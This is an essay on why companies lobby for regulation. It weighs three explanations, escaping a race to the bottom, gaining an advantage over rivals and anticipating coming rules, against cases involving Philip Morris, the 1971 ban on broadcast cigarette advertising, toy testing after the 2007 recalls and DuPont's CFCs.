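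The sample also includes only companies that lobbied and made their position clear, and most reports in the draft neither supported nor opposed a rule in recognisable terms. The companies in the draft had average sales of about $19 billion, so even the smaller ones were not like the ten small firms in the example. A small firm that mildly favours a rule may not bother to lobby for it, while one that expects the rule to force it to close has a strong reason to object. If so, the reports would make small firms look more opposed than they are.

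Macedoni and Weinberger did not test the escape view. A large company may support a safety rule because it loses more customers than a small firm does when careless rivals have accidents. It would then favour regulation because of its size, even if no competitor closed. Macedoni and Weinberger did find that more small firms close in industries where regulation increases, and that heavily regulated industries tend to become more concentrated. But they accept that these patterns do not prove that regulation caused the closures, and a company may benefit from a rival's closure without having sought it.

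### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco act

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and market tobacco products. Macedoni and Weinberger use it as their leading example. Philip Morris, the dominant American cigarette company and maker of Marlboro, was the industry's loudest supporter of the bill, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The fiercest opponents were smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard.

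The Act imposed costly testing and reporting requirements on every cigarette company and restricted their advertising. It also required the FDA's permission for new products but exempted those already on the market in February 2007, so newcomers needed approval that established brands did not. Yandle regarded this kind of distinction between old and new as a clue that bootleggers were at work.

Philip Morris could spread the cost of testing over far more cigarettes than the makers of discount brands such as Bronco and Roger. But this does not explain very well why Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, since both could afford laboratories and lawyers. They may have worried more about its limits on advertising, because most smokers already knew Marlboro and its rivals needed to advertise to win them over. A 1970 law had already banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and the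 new law restricted what was left.

Philip Morris did not gain the monopoly that critics feared. Its Marlboro brand had about two-fifths of the American cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019. The industry did become more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, but both companies had opposed the Act. Philip Morris may still have benefited, because it might have lost customers to cheaper brands without the Act, but nobody knows what Marlboro's share would have been in that case.

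Smoking declined over the same period, from about a fifth of American adults in 2009 to about one in seven in 2019. But the decline had started decades before the Act, and higher taxes, bans on smoking in public places and the spread of e-cigarettes probably contributed to it, so the Act's own effect on smoking is uncertain. Philip Morris's support for the Act is good evidence that the company expected to cope better than its rivals, but weak evidence about whether the law was good for the public.

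### Rules that favour large firms and protect the public

Defenders of a rule can accept that it helps large firms and still think it worth having. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, criticised economists who treated a group's support for a policy that benefits it as evidence that the policy harms the public. He argued that their theory explains which groups have political power, not whether a policy is good. Powerful groups can also use their influence to prevent regulation. Cotton and textile companies, for instance, helped weaken the standards for flammable fabrics. Someone who distrusts a rule because large companies want it should be equally suspicious when large companies block one.

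The FDA, for example, requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument. He accepts that such rules may improve health on balance even though they reduce competition, and he makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but led many small banks to leave the market.

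The costs of such rules are often easier to measure than their benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Frey and Presidente found that it reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller firms more heavily. Johnson and colleagues found that websites turned to large suppliers of web technology after the law took effect in 2018. But none of the studies in the review measured how much privacy people gained, and a reader who looked only at the companies' accounts would see only the law's harms.

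The same is true of the laboratory example. The large firm gains 5 million and the small firms lose 40 million, so the industry is 35 million worse off. Some customers lose too, because half of the small firms' sales disappear. If the laboratories prevent injuries worth 200 million, the rule is probably still worthwhile. It also constrains the large firm, and that firm's laboratory is no less useful because the firm profits when its rivals close.

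However, anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that a large firm's willingness to pay for a rule is a sign that the rule is well designed. The alternative that costs 1% of sales would cost the eleven firms 12 million in total and close none of them. If it prevented the same injuries, it would be the better rule, but the large firm would campaign against it. Macedoni and Weinberger warn that governments may also set stricter standards than consumers' interests justify when large firms support them. A government that relies on those firms for advice could adopt a rule that protects the public but damages competition unnecessarily. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture if the industry had deliberately brought it about.

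Lawmakers can limit a rule's burden on small firms by exempting them or setting lighter requirements. But this is risky when a small firm can do as much harm as a large one. For example, exempting small mills from the 1833 Factory Act would have excluded many of the mills that relied most on child labor.

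## The view that firms ask because rules are coming anyway

A firm may ask for a rule because it thinks the government will regulate it anyway, even if it is neither trapped in a race to the bottom nor hoping to hurt its rivals. On the anticipation view, the firm would prefer no rule but no longer expects to avoid one. It can still influence which rule it gets, when the rule starts and who writes it.

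Suppose a strict law would cost a firm 10 million a year and a mild one 4 million. If the firm sees a 60% chance that the strict law will pass, waiting costs it an average of 6 million a year, so it gains 2 million by backing the mild law. If the chance is below 40%, it does better to oppose both. The firm's position can therefore change while its business, its rivals and the danger to the public stay the same.

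This assumes that the mild law will last. If there is still a 30% chance that the strict law will replace it, the average cost is 5.8 million and the firm has gained almost nothing. So firms that hedge this way want an end to pressure for a stricter law as well as a weaker standard. They may also want delay, since every year without the strict law saves 10 million. A single national law can spare them from complying with many state laws, and if it preempts (overrides) state law, it can remove the strictest ones. A firm that supports a bill in principle also has a better chance of helping to draft its definitions and exemptions than one that opposes it. Motives like these may be behind DuPont's fear of domestic regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals and the carmakers' 1966 offer to police themselves.

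### Opposing, supporting and hedging

The political scientist Jonas Meckling argues in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) that a firm's strategy depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from a policy and on how much pressure for regulation it perceives.

| | Little pressure for a rule | Strong pressure for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm expects to lose | Opposes | Hedges |
| Firm expects to gain | Stays out | Supports |

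He applied this scheme to the EU's carbon market and concluded that hedging was increasingly common. The scheme also implies that firms that would gain from a rule may keep quiet until it has a chance of passing. A firm that asks for a rule after a threat of regulation could therefore have wanted it all along.

Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call a firm's support sincere if the policy suits its economic interests, and strategic if the firm would prefer a different policy but doubts it can get it. To tell the two apart, they look at how each firm makes its money and whether it takes the same position in every setting.

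They studied American climate policy, including a 2009 bill to create a national carbon market, in which companies would trade a limited number of emission permits. By 2007 many chief executives thought that some federal regulation was almost inevitable. The Supreme Court ruled on greenhouse gases that year, and in 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would regulate them itself if Congress did not. California and seven eastern states were also setting up carbon markets.

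American Electric Power and Duke Energy, which generated 84% and nearly 70% of their power from coal, came to support a national carbon market. Duke also joined a coalition of companies whose proposals became a model for the bill. Jim Rogers, Duke's chief executive, said that when a parade forms in Washington, one can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". But these companies wanted most of their permits free and strongly opposed auctions. Some companies in the coalition also stayed in trade associations that were working against such laws. Exelon, by contrast, generated more than 90% of its power from nuclear plants and expected the bill to bring it a net gain equal to 36% of its operating income. Vormedal and Meckling judge Exelon's support sincere and Duke's strategic. The bill passed the House but not the Senate, so nobody learned how the coal-burning supporters would have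 behaved under it.

Inferring a company's motives from its assets can lead to wrong conclusions. A utility that burns coal might sincerely want a carbon law so that it knows what to build next, but a researcher using this method would still classify its support as strategic.

Hedging can also lead firms to accept demanding rules. In 2007 American carmakers lobbied against a fuel-economy target of 35 miles per gallon by 2020, and lost. By 2011 they publicly supported a target of 54.5 by 2025, although they still depended on petrol and diesel cars. In the meantime General Motors and Chrysler had come close to bankruptcy and taken government money. California also wanted stricter rules of its own, which 13 other states and the District of Columbia would have followed, splitting the national market in two.

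Companies that support a rule under pressure may stop supporting it as it tightens. Genovese and Tvinnereim (2018) argue in *Who Opposes Climate Regulation?* that when a government introduces a policy gradually, companies may favour its mild first phase and oppose it later.

### Doing just enough to head off a law

Firms can also respond to the threat of regulation by restraining themselves, hoping their critics will leave them alone. An executive of the American home appliance manufacturers' association said that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out when this succeeds.

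The model has three stages. In the first, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, in a way they cannot easily reverse, such as by building cleaner plants. In the second, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort, because people have to learn about the problem, find each other and agree on what to demand. If they go ahead, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. In the third, the firms produce and sell their goods. Each side anticipates the later stages, so the firms start by working out how much they would have to cut to make a campaign not worth the effort.

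For example, suppose each unit of pollution cut costs the firms 1 and is worth 2 to the public. If the firms have done nothing, a campaign leads to a law that requires them to cut 60 units. Each unit they have already cut reduces that requirement by only half a unit. If they voluntarily cut 40, the law would therefore require 40 more, for a total of 80.

If a campaign for a law would cost the public 80, firms can prevent it by voluntarily cutting 40 units. The campaign would then bring only another 40 units of cuts, worth 80 to the public, which just repays its cost. The firms spend 40 instead of the 60 that a law would have cost them if they had done nothing.

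| Cost of a campaign | What happens | Pollution cut | Firms' cost | Public's gain after campaign costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Firms wait, public wins a law | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 80 | Firms cut voluntarily, no campaign | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 130 | Firms do nothing, no campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a campaign costs 130, the firms face no threat of a law and have no reason to cut. When it costs 50, they would have to cut 70 units to prevent it. The law would require less, so they wait for the law. Firms therefore restrain themselves voluntarily only when campaigning is neither too expensive nor too cheap.

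In the middle row, the public is better off than if it had fought for the law, which would have gained it only 40 after paying for the campaign. In their 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues find that this holds more generally under certain conditions. They also warn that making campaigns cheaper can leave both sides worse off, as in the first row. But firms cut less pollution than they would under a law. Cutting another 20 units would be worth 40 to the public and cost the firms only 20, but nobody has a reason to campaign for it.

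Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the chemicals were unregulated. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of a law. Because heavy pollution might itself lead people to join, they predicted each state's membership from its other characteristics. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases.

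This supports the claim that firms clean up when they feel threatened, though not necessarily by a law. Companies in states with many conservationists may also worry about boycotts, or employ managers who care more about pollution. In 1987 the federal government began making companies' pollution releases public, which could have embarrassed them into acting. The figures also don't show whether the cuts prevented any legislation.

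Experiments offer more direct evidence that voluntary action reduces demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, even though activists and officials might be expected to recognise the tactic. But answers in an experiment may not predict what people do in a real campaign, when opponents can point out how little a programme achieves.

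The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can head off a law in more circumstances if they coordinate. This creates a new collective-action problem, because firms that do nothing also benefit when the threat recedes. An industry may therefore need the government's help even to carry out a voluntary plan. American cigarette companies asked for such help in 1969.

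### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In the 1960s six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. Most of their costs were outside their control and they earned only about one and a half cents a pack, so they had little room to cut prices and competed mainly through advertising. Doron (1979), in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, argues that the advertisements mostly persuaded smokers to change brands. A Philip Morris executive said the same in 1971, but the company had an interest in denying that it recruited new smokers. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), a statistical study, provides better evidence. It found that advertising had no significant effect on the demand for cigarettes but stimulated competition between companies before the ban.

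If so, the companies were trapped into advertising. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others, but if they all stopped, they would sell about as many cigarettes and save the money. The trap concerned their marketing budgets rather than their customers' health.

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, applied its fairness doctrine to cigarettes, so stations that carried cigarette commercials also had to broadcast the case against smoking. Between 1968 and 1970 they gave anti-smoking groups free airtime worth about $50 million a year. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year in that period, compared with 1.6% a year over 1964–1970 as a whole. In his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that no cigarette company could stop advertising for fear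 of losing ground to the others, even though more advertising put more anti-smoking messages on the air.

By 1969 they also faced two regulatory threats. The FCC had proposed its own ban on cigarette commercials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, was preparing to require health warnings in cigarette advertisements, and the law that had prevented it from doing so had just expired.

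In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, told the Senate that cigarette companies would take their commercials off the air by September 1970, or sooner if broadcasters released them from their contracts. The companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law, because a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. The broadcasters, who stood to lose the revenue, had proposed phasing the commercials out over four years, but the companies rejected this as too slow.

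Congress responded with a ban, which President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970 and which took effect on 2 January 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The same law delayed the FTC's action and prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising and packaging more strictly. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to carry the anti-smoking replies, and most of them disappeared.

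The companies moved some of their advertising to newspapers and magazines, where no fairness doctrine applied. Even so, Doron reports that they spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that spending stayed below its earlier average for the next five years. The ban also made it harder for a new company to launch a national brand, so it fits the advantage view as well. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith Barney had estimated that a ban that year would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R.J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Lorillard and Liggett & Myers. This shows that before the companies made their offer, people in finance expected them to benefit from a ban, though a forecast does not show what happened to profits or share prices.

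Cigarette sales rose an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. Doron and Wright both blame the loss of the anti-smoking messages. That is plausible, but Doron compares falling consumption per person before the ban with rising total sales after it. The population was growing, so total sales would have risen somewhat even if each person had smoked the same amount. Doron also notes that smokers were switching to milder cigarettes and may have smoked more of them to get the same nicotine.

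The harm done by the ban depends on what would have happened without it. If the commercials and the replies had both continued, smoking would probably have fallen further. But if the FCC had imposed its own ban, the replies would also have lost their legal basis. In that case, the companies' main gains from Congress were the delay at the FTC and the limits on the states.

On either account, the ban helped the companies much more than it helped the public. It freed them from a real trap and did not really constrain them, since they would all have been glad to stop advertising on television together. Its supporters in Congress mainly wanted to protect young people from television advertising. The ban did remove the commercials, but Doron cites a 1976 study for the American Cancer Society which found that growing numbers of young people were taking up smoking. A few members of the House had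 objected that the bill protected the industry, while many opponents of smoking celebrated it as a victory.

### Can the anticipation view be wrong?

Critics can object that the anticipation view fits almost any request, because most large industries face some threat of regulation at any given time. Nor does it prove much that the threat came before the request, since a trapped firm has good reason to wait until a law has a chance of passing before it pays for a campaign. The cigarette companies made their offer a few months after the FCC proposed its ban, but the trap had also become more expensive for them since 1967.

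Testing this view requires identifying the threat independently of the firm's request. The threat should be a dated event, such as a bill, an agency's proposal or a court ruling, that could leave the firm worse off than the rule it asks for. In the example of the two laws, a firm that saw only a 10% chance of the strict law would expect to lose 1 million a year by waiting. If it still supported the mild law at a cost of 4 million, hedging could not explain its support.

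The clearest evidence against the view would be a firm asking for rules before there was any threat of regulation, especially if its internal forecasts from the time show that it did not expect any. The forecasts matter because a company may learn of a coming rule before the public does. Other evidence against the view would be a firm asking for a stricter or earlier rule than any the government was considering, or opposing preemption that would have spared it from tougher state laws.

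Another test is what a firm does once the threat is gone, for instance after an election or a court ruling. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to turn back into opposition quickly. If the firm keeps lobbying for the same rule, it probably wants the rule for some other reason, but it may have acquired that reason since it first asked. A company that has paid for cleaner machinery gains from a law that makes its rivals buy the same, even if it first supported the law only to avoid a worse one. The test is therefore most informative when the threat disappears before the firm has spent much on complying.

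## How the three views can be told apart

One test is seldom enough to tell why a firm asked for a rule. For example, a firm trapped in a race to the bottom and a firm that fears a harsher law may both wait until legislators are ready to act. Asking several questions about the same case is more useful, because the three views imply different answers to at least some of them.

| Question | Escape view | Advantage view | Anticipation view |
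|---|---|---|---|
| Did the firm ask before a law became likely? | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Does the rule cost the firm that asked? | Yes, but it gains from its rivals' compliance | Perhaps, but its rivals pay more | Yes, but less than the law it feared |
| Does the rule fall harder on rivals? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Who wrote the details? | The firm needs no special terms | The firm sought terms that hurt rivals | The firm sought milder or later terms |
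| Does someone outside the firms' control check compliance? | The firm wants this for everyone | The firm wants it mainly for rivals | The firm would rather avoid it |
| Did the rule tighten or loosen later? | The firm defends it | The firm defends the parts that burden rivals | The firm tries to loosen it once the threat has passed |

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect. A firm's internal documents may also show what it wanted, but not whether it succeeded. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the railways could make good use of the commission that regulated them. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter proves only that one interested observer thought the railways could control the commission, though scholars have often cited it as proof that they did.

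Share prices can show who expected to gain. An event study compares a company's share price around a piece of news with the price one would expect from the rest of the market. When a bill suddenly looks more likely to pass, shares across the industry should rise if every firm is trapped. If one firm expects to profit at its rivals' expense, its shares should rise and theirs should fall. A firm that is hedging should lose value when a strict bill appears and recover some of it when a milder bill replaces it. The method is less reliable if investors saw the news coming, and it leaves out most small firms because their shares aren't traded.

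How much a rule costs a firm depends on what the firm did before. A company that already ran every test a new law requires pays little to comply. Its rivals may pay a lot, and some may close, but closures are weak evidence of a plan to get rid of them. They are stronger evidence for the advantage view if the customers went to the firm that asked for the rule, and if that firm expected them to.

A firm's later behaviour can be ambiguous too. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped seeking changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it. He presumed they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because American laws are hard to change, or because the public supports it.

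### What it takes to prove capture

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving regulatory capture requires showing that an industry deliberately helped move policy away from the public interest. They don't say whether the public interest is defined by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by a cost-benefit analysis, so anyone who alleges capture has to choose a definition and defend it.

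They insist on intent and action because an industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of serving the public. They compare a motive to a son's quarrel with his father a few days before the father is murdered. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him.

The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band shows the danger of inferring capture from who benefits. The decision protected existing stations from new competitors, and scholars came to see it as a classic case of capture. But Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

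Capture is weak if the public still gains from the rule overall, and strong if the public loses. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 60, so the public gains 40. If the industry's influence reduces the benefits by 20, the public still gains 20 and the capture is weak. If it reduces them by 50, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. The same loss of benefits can therefore be weak capture of a very valuable rule and strong capture of one that was barely worth having.

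Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think industries now try to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture, more often than they try to build barriers against newcomers. So a firm's support for a law does not rule out capture, since the firm may later work to weaken enforcement.

Their standard may be too strict to be much use in practice. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, says they admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market, comes closest, but even there they find the industry's intent hard to prove. If the standard is that hard to meet, a failure to prove capture is only modest evidence that none occurred.

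### When a lobby's interest is also the public's

Self-interested lobbying can also produce good rules. In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley (2015) gives the example of a carbon tax, which he thought fossil fuel companies could block in the United States. He suggests subsidising clean energy firms instead. As they grow, they will lobby for a carbon tax because it would hurt their competitors, and they may eventually have enough influence to get one.

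The fossil fuel companies would have good reason to stop this plan at the start, but Wansley gives three reasons why they might not. Their managers may care little about a threat that will arrive after they have left. An industry that is powerful in Washington may be weaker in some states. And winning a subsidy is politically easier than imposing a tax, so a group that can block taxes on itself can't always block subsidies for others.

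Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, since the tax would serve the public interest, but the disagreement is mostly about what the word means. Like Kahn, Wansley judges a rule separately from the motives of the firms that want it. His plan is risky because clean energy firms with that much influence could presumably keep their subsidies long after they stopped needing them.

### Toy safety after the 2007 recalls

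In 2007, companies recalled millions of Chinese-made toys from American shops. Some had magnets that could injure children who swallowed them, and others had lead paint, which had been illegal on toys for about thirty years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, did not require companies to test toys before selling them.

The industry had already tried a voluntary approach to lead. In the late 1990s its trade association found that lead mostly got into toys when suppliers ignored manufacturers' specifications, and it responded with an education programme, according to CPSC's *Toy Manufacturers Agree to Rid Products of Lead*. A similar problem seems to have occurred in 2007. The head of the retailer Toys "R" Us told senators that someone had apparently switched to illegal paint between tests.

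His testimony is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (2008), which also records how quickly the industry changed its position. On 18 June 2007 Carter Keithley, president of the Toy Industry Association, defended voluntary standards and said that a government system could never cope with the number of products. On 12 September he asked for mandatory testing and supported a pending Senate bill in principle.

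In the meantime Mattel, the largest American toy maker, had announced several big recalls. In August the acting head of the CPSC said the agency was having "rather aggressive conversations" with the industry about testing, according to AJOT's *US agency, lawmakers seek tests of China-made toys*. So the association asked for a law only when one was already likely, as the anticipation view predicts.

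But the recalls had also given toy makers a reason to feel trapped. Keithley said that only two of the eleven companies that recalled toys for lead paint that year were among his 500 members. Time's *It's September. Do you know where your children's Christmas toys are coming* attributed the request to fear that wary parents would lose confidence before the holidays. A careful toy maker could lose sales because of a careless competitor, so we cannot tell the two views apart from the dates alone.

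Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, told the senators that his company now tested every batch of paint and samples of finished toys from every production run. He wanted the same kind of testing for the whole industry, to create a "level playing field". Because Mattel was already testing before the law required it, critics could not ask why it was waiting for a law, but a testing law would also add little to its costs.

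Mattel had been less cooperative about an existing rule that required companies to tell the CPSC immediately about dangerous products. It had collected 32 reports of loose screws in a toy farm before it approached the agency, and in March 2007 it agreed to pay $975,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Sally Greenberg of Consumers Union, a consumer group, raised this at the September hearing.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law in August 2008. It went further than the association had requested, since it also covered children's clothing and chemicals that soften plastic. The Consumer Federation of America had pointed out that an earlier version required testing only against mandatory standards, while many toy hazards were covered only by the industry's voluntary standard. The final Act made that standard mandatory, so toy makers could not comply by testing for only a few hazards.

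### Small makers and Mattel's laboratories

Testing is a fixed cost, so it was hardest on small producers. A hat maker in Maine told a local newspaper that testing each component of a new hat could cost up to $2,000, and she gave up children's hats (Claims Journal, 2009). At that price, testing three components adds $60 per hat for a maker who sells 100 and 6 cents per hat for a company that sells 100,000. Assembly's *Protecting Consumers at the Expense of Manufacturers* describes a Texas maker of custom plush toys that closed at the end of its third year and blamed both the economy and the Act.

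In MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008), the founder of the Handmade Toy Alliance, which represented such businesses, supported the Act's standards "100 percent" but thought its enforcement made sense only for large companies. His position is close to the escape view's prediction about standards and the advantage view's prediction about costs.

Still, Mattel probably gained few customers from these closures. The plush toys cost between $25 and $135, and a parent who wanted one was unlikely to buy a Barbie instead. Mattel's main rivals, such as Hasbro, could afford to test their toys. The association that had asked for the law also consisted mostly of small firms, with more than three-quarters of its members selling less than $5 million a year. Its board may have listened more to the large members, though.

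The rules about who does the testing are better evidence for the advantage view. In September 2007 the association's plan was for companies to hire independent laboratories (Krauskopf, 2007, *Congress Looks Into Mattel After Toy Recalls; Toymakers Call For Safety Tests*). But the Act also allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the CPSC accepted it as "firewalled" against pressure from the company. Mattel pushed hard for this provision while the bill was in Congress, and in 2009 seven of its laboratories became the first to qualify (Claims Journal, 2009).

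*Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell 2009) describes the substantial conditions such a laboratory had to meet. The CPSC had to find that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent laboratory. The laboratory's staff had to be able to report pressure from the company confidentially. An outside body had to accredit the laboratory and re-examine it at least every two years. The CPSC's reviewers recommended all seven laboratories but refused two of them permission for particular tests, because their accreditation papers did not properly cover those tests.

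Don Mays of Consumers Union nevertheless compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Another critic, quoted in California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*, said it gave Mattel a competitive advantage because other companies still had to pay outside laboratories. In 2010 the CPSC recognised four more firewalled laboratories, two of which belonged to other companies, so Mattel no longer had that advantage to itself.

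Mattel's lobbying for the provision meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of action, and its intent is fairly clear. But to show a shift away from the public interest, a critic would need evidence that Mattel's laboratories miss hazards that independent ones would catch. As of September 2009, Mattel had not had a lead recall since 2007. This is encouraging, but the CPSC had only just approved the laboratories, so the record mainly reflects the changes Mattel made after its recalls. Even if its laboratories were laxer, the capture would probably be weak, since lax testing with outside accreditation is likely better than no required testing.

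Recall figures for the whole industry are also hard to interpret, because recalls can rise when companies test more, even if toys have not become more dangerous. The head of Toys "R" Us expected more recalls in the autumn of 2007 because companies were retesting toys already on sale. Injury figures are not much more useful for lead, because it usually harms children gradually and doctors can seldom trace the harm to one toy. Magnet injuries are easier to count, but the voluntary standard did not address dangerous magnets until May 2007, so earlier tests against it could have missed them.

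*The repercussions of the Product Safety Improvement Act* (Dimsdale, 2010) reported that small makers were still complaining to the Senate in December 2010. Congress amended the Act in 2011 and relaxed some testing requirements for the smallest manufacturers. That October, the commission announced that it had voted 3–2 for rules requiring companies to keep testing their products periodically (CPSC, 2011). The law became easier for many of the firms that had opposed it, while most others had to keep paying for tests. Large makers who wanted the Act mainly to drive out small ones would have been disappointed.

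### What comparing cases cannot settle

A company can have several motives for the same request. Mattel may have wanted to win back parents, influence a bill it expected to pass, and save money on laboratories. The questions can link a motive to one part of a law, as they link the advantage view to the firewalled laboratories, but they can't measure how much each motive mattered. Managers in the same company may also have disagreed.

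People also remember successful requests better than failed ones. A request that leads to a law leaves hearings, compliance records and often lawsuits, while one that Congress ignores may leave only a press release. Requests are also unusual. Sam Peltzman observes, in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, that industries often resist new regulation and then play a prominent part in shaping it once it exists. We cannot learn how often trapped firms stay silent by looking only at cases in which firms asked for rules.

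Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened without the request. A toy-testing bill was already before the Senate in September 2007 and the recalls had alarmed parents, so Congress might have passed a similar Act over the industry's objections, or the industry might have delayed it until the public lost interest. Mattel's influence on the laboratory provision is easier to judge than the industry's influence on whether the Act passed, because comparing successive drafts of a bill can show which clauses changed after a company lobbied for them.

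## Ozone-depleting chemicals: what DuPont gained and gave up

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. The American chemical company DuPont began selling them in the 1930s under the name Freon. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put DuPont's mid-1970s share at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for twelve years, then asked for an international limit in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them.

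### A pledge and a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

DuPont officials pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. They did not define credible research, which left the company to judge when the condition was met. They asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. The chemical industry contributed $3–5 million towards that work. A DuPont spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses were worth more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

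DuPont was more accommodating about laws that did not single out its products. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became its chairman in 1974, thought that fighting environmental laws in public did the industry more harm than good. In 1976 he told Richard Heckert, a senior vice-president, to help Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, which could require companies to test new chemicals at their own expense before selling them. Shapiro later wrote that cooperating had produced a much better bill than all-out resistance would have, which is the reasoning of the anticipation view. But it is unclear from his remark which clauses DuPont changed, or whether the public lost anything as a result. In 1980 DuPont also broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites.

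Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and companies that sold them began to stop using CFCs before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would phase out CFC propellants. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required labels on them. Federal agencies then phased out all but essential uses of CFCs in aerosols, with a ban in 1978.

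Most European governments did not follow, so the British company ICI and the French company Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. The figure probably overstates the law's effect, because many customers had already left. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them close to where they sold them. The American producers' home market shrank while their rivals' markets did not, so their share could fall even if European firms took none of their customers. The smaller market left American producers with idle plants and little power to raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

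### Why substitutes could not sell

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company later projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Customers had no reason to pay that much while CFCs were legal.

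Suppose a producer sells 100 kilograms of CFCs at 1.00 a kilogram. They cost 0.95 a kilogram to make, so it earns 5. A substitute costs 5 a kilogram to make and would sell for 7. If one producer switches alone, its customers buy CFCs from its rivals and it earns nothing. If a law makes every producer switch and customers then use only half as much, the same firm sells 50 kilograms and earns 100, before paying for its new plant. Customers would hardly notice the higher price, because a refrigerator that costs 500 and contains one kilogram would cost 6 more, or about 1%.

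This is a collective-action trap because of the producers' profits, not because of ozone loss. In the earlier example of two firms and a safeguard, careless firms lost their customers' trust. Here the producers would gain from a ban even if nobody worried about ozone, because it would replace a cheap product that earned them little with an expensive one that earned them more. They resemble the cigarette companies that wanted to stop advertising on television. A ban would also suit large producers more than small ones, since the substitutes required difficult chemical engineering and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

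The race to the bottom was not enough to make DuPont ask for a rule in 1980. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and the EPA proposed to extend its restrictions from aerosols to other uses and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist the proposal. It had some reason to oppose an American ban, which would have left European producers free to continue, but it did not campaign for an international ban either.

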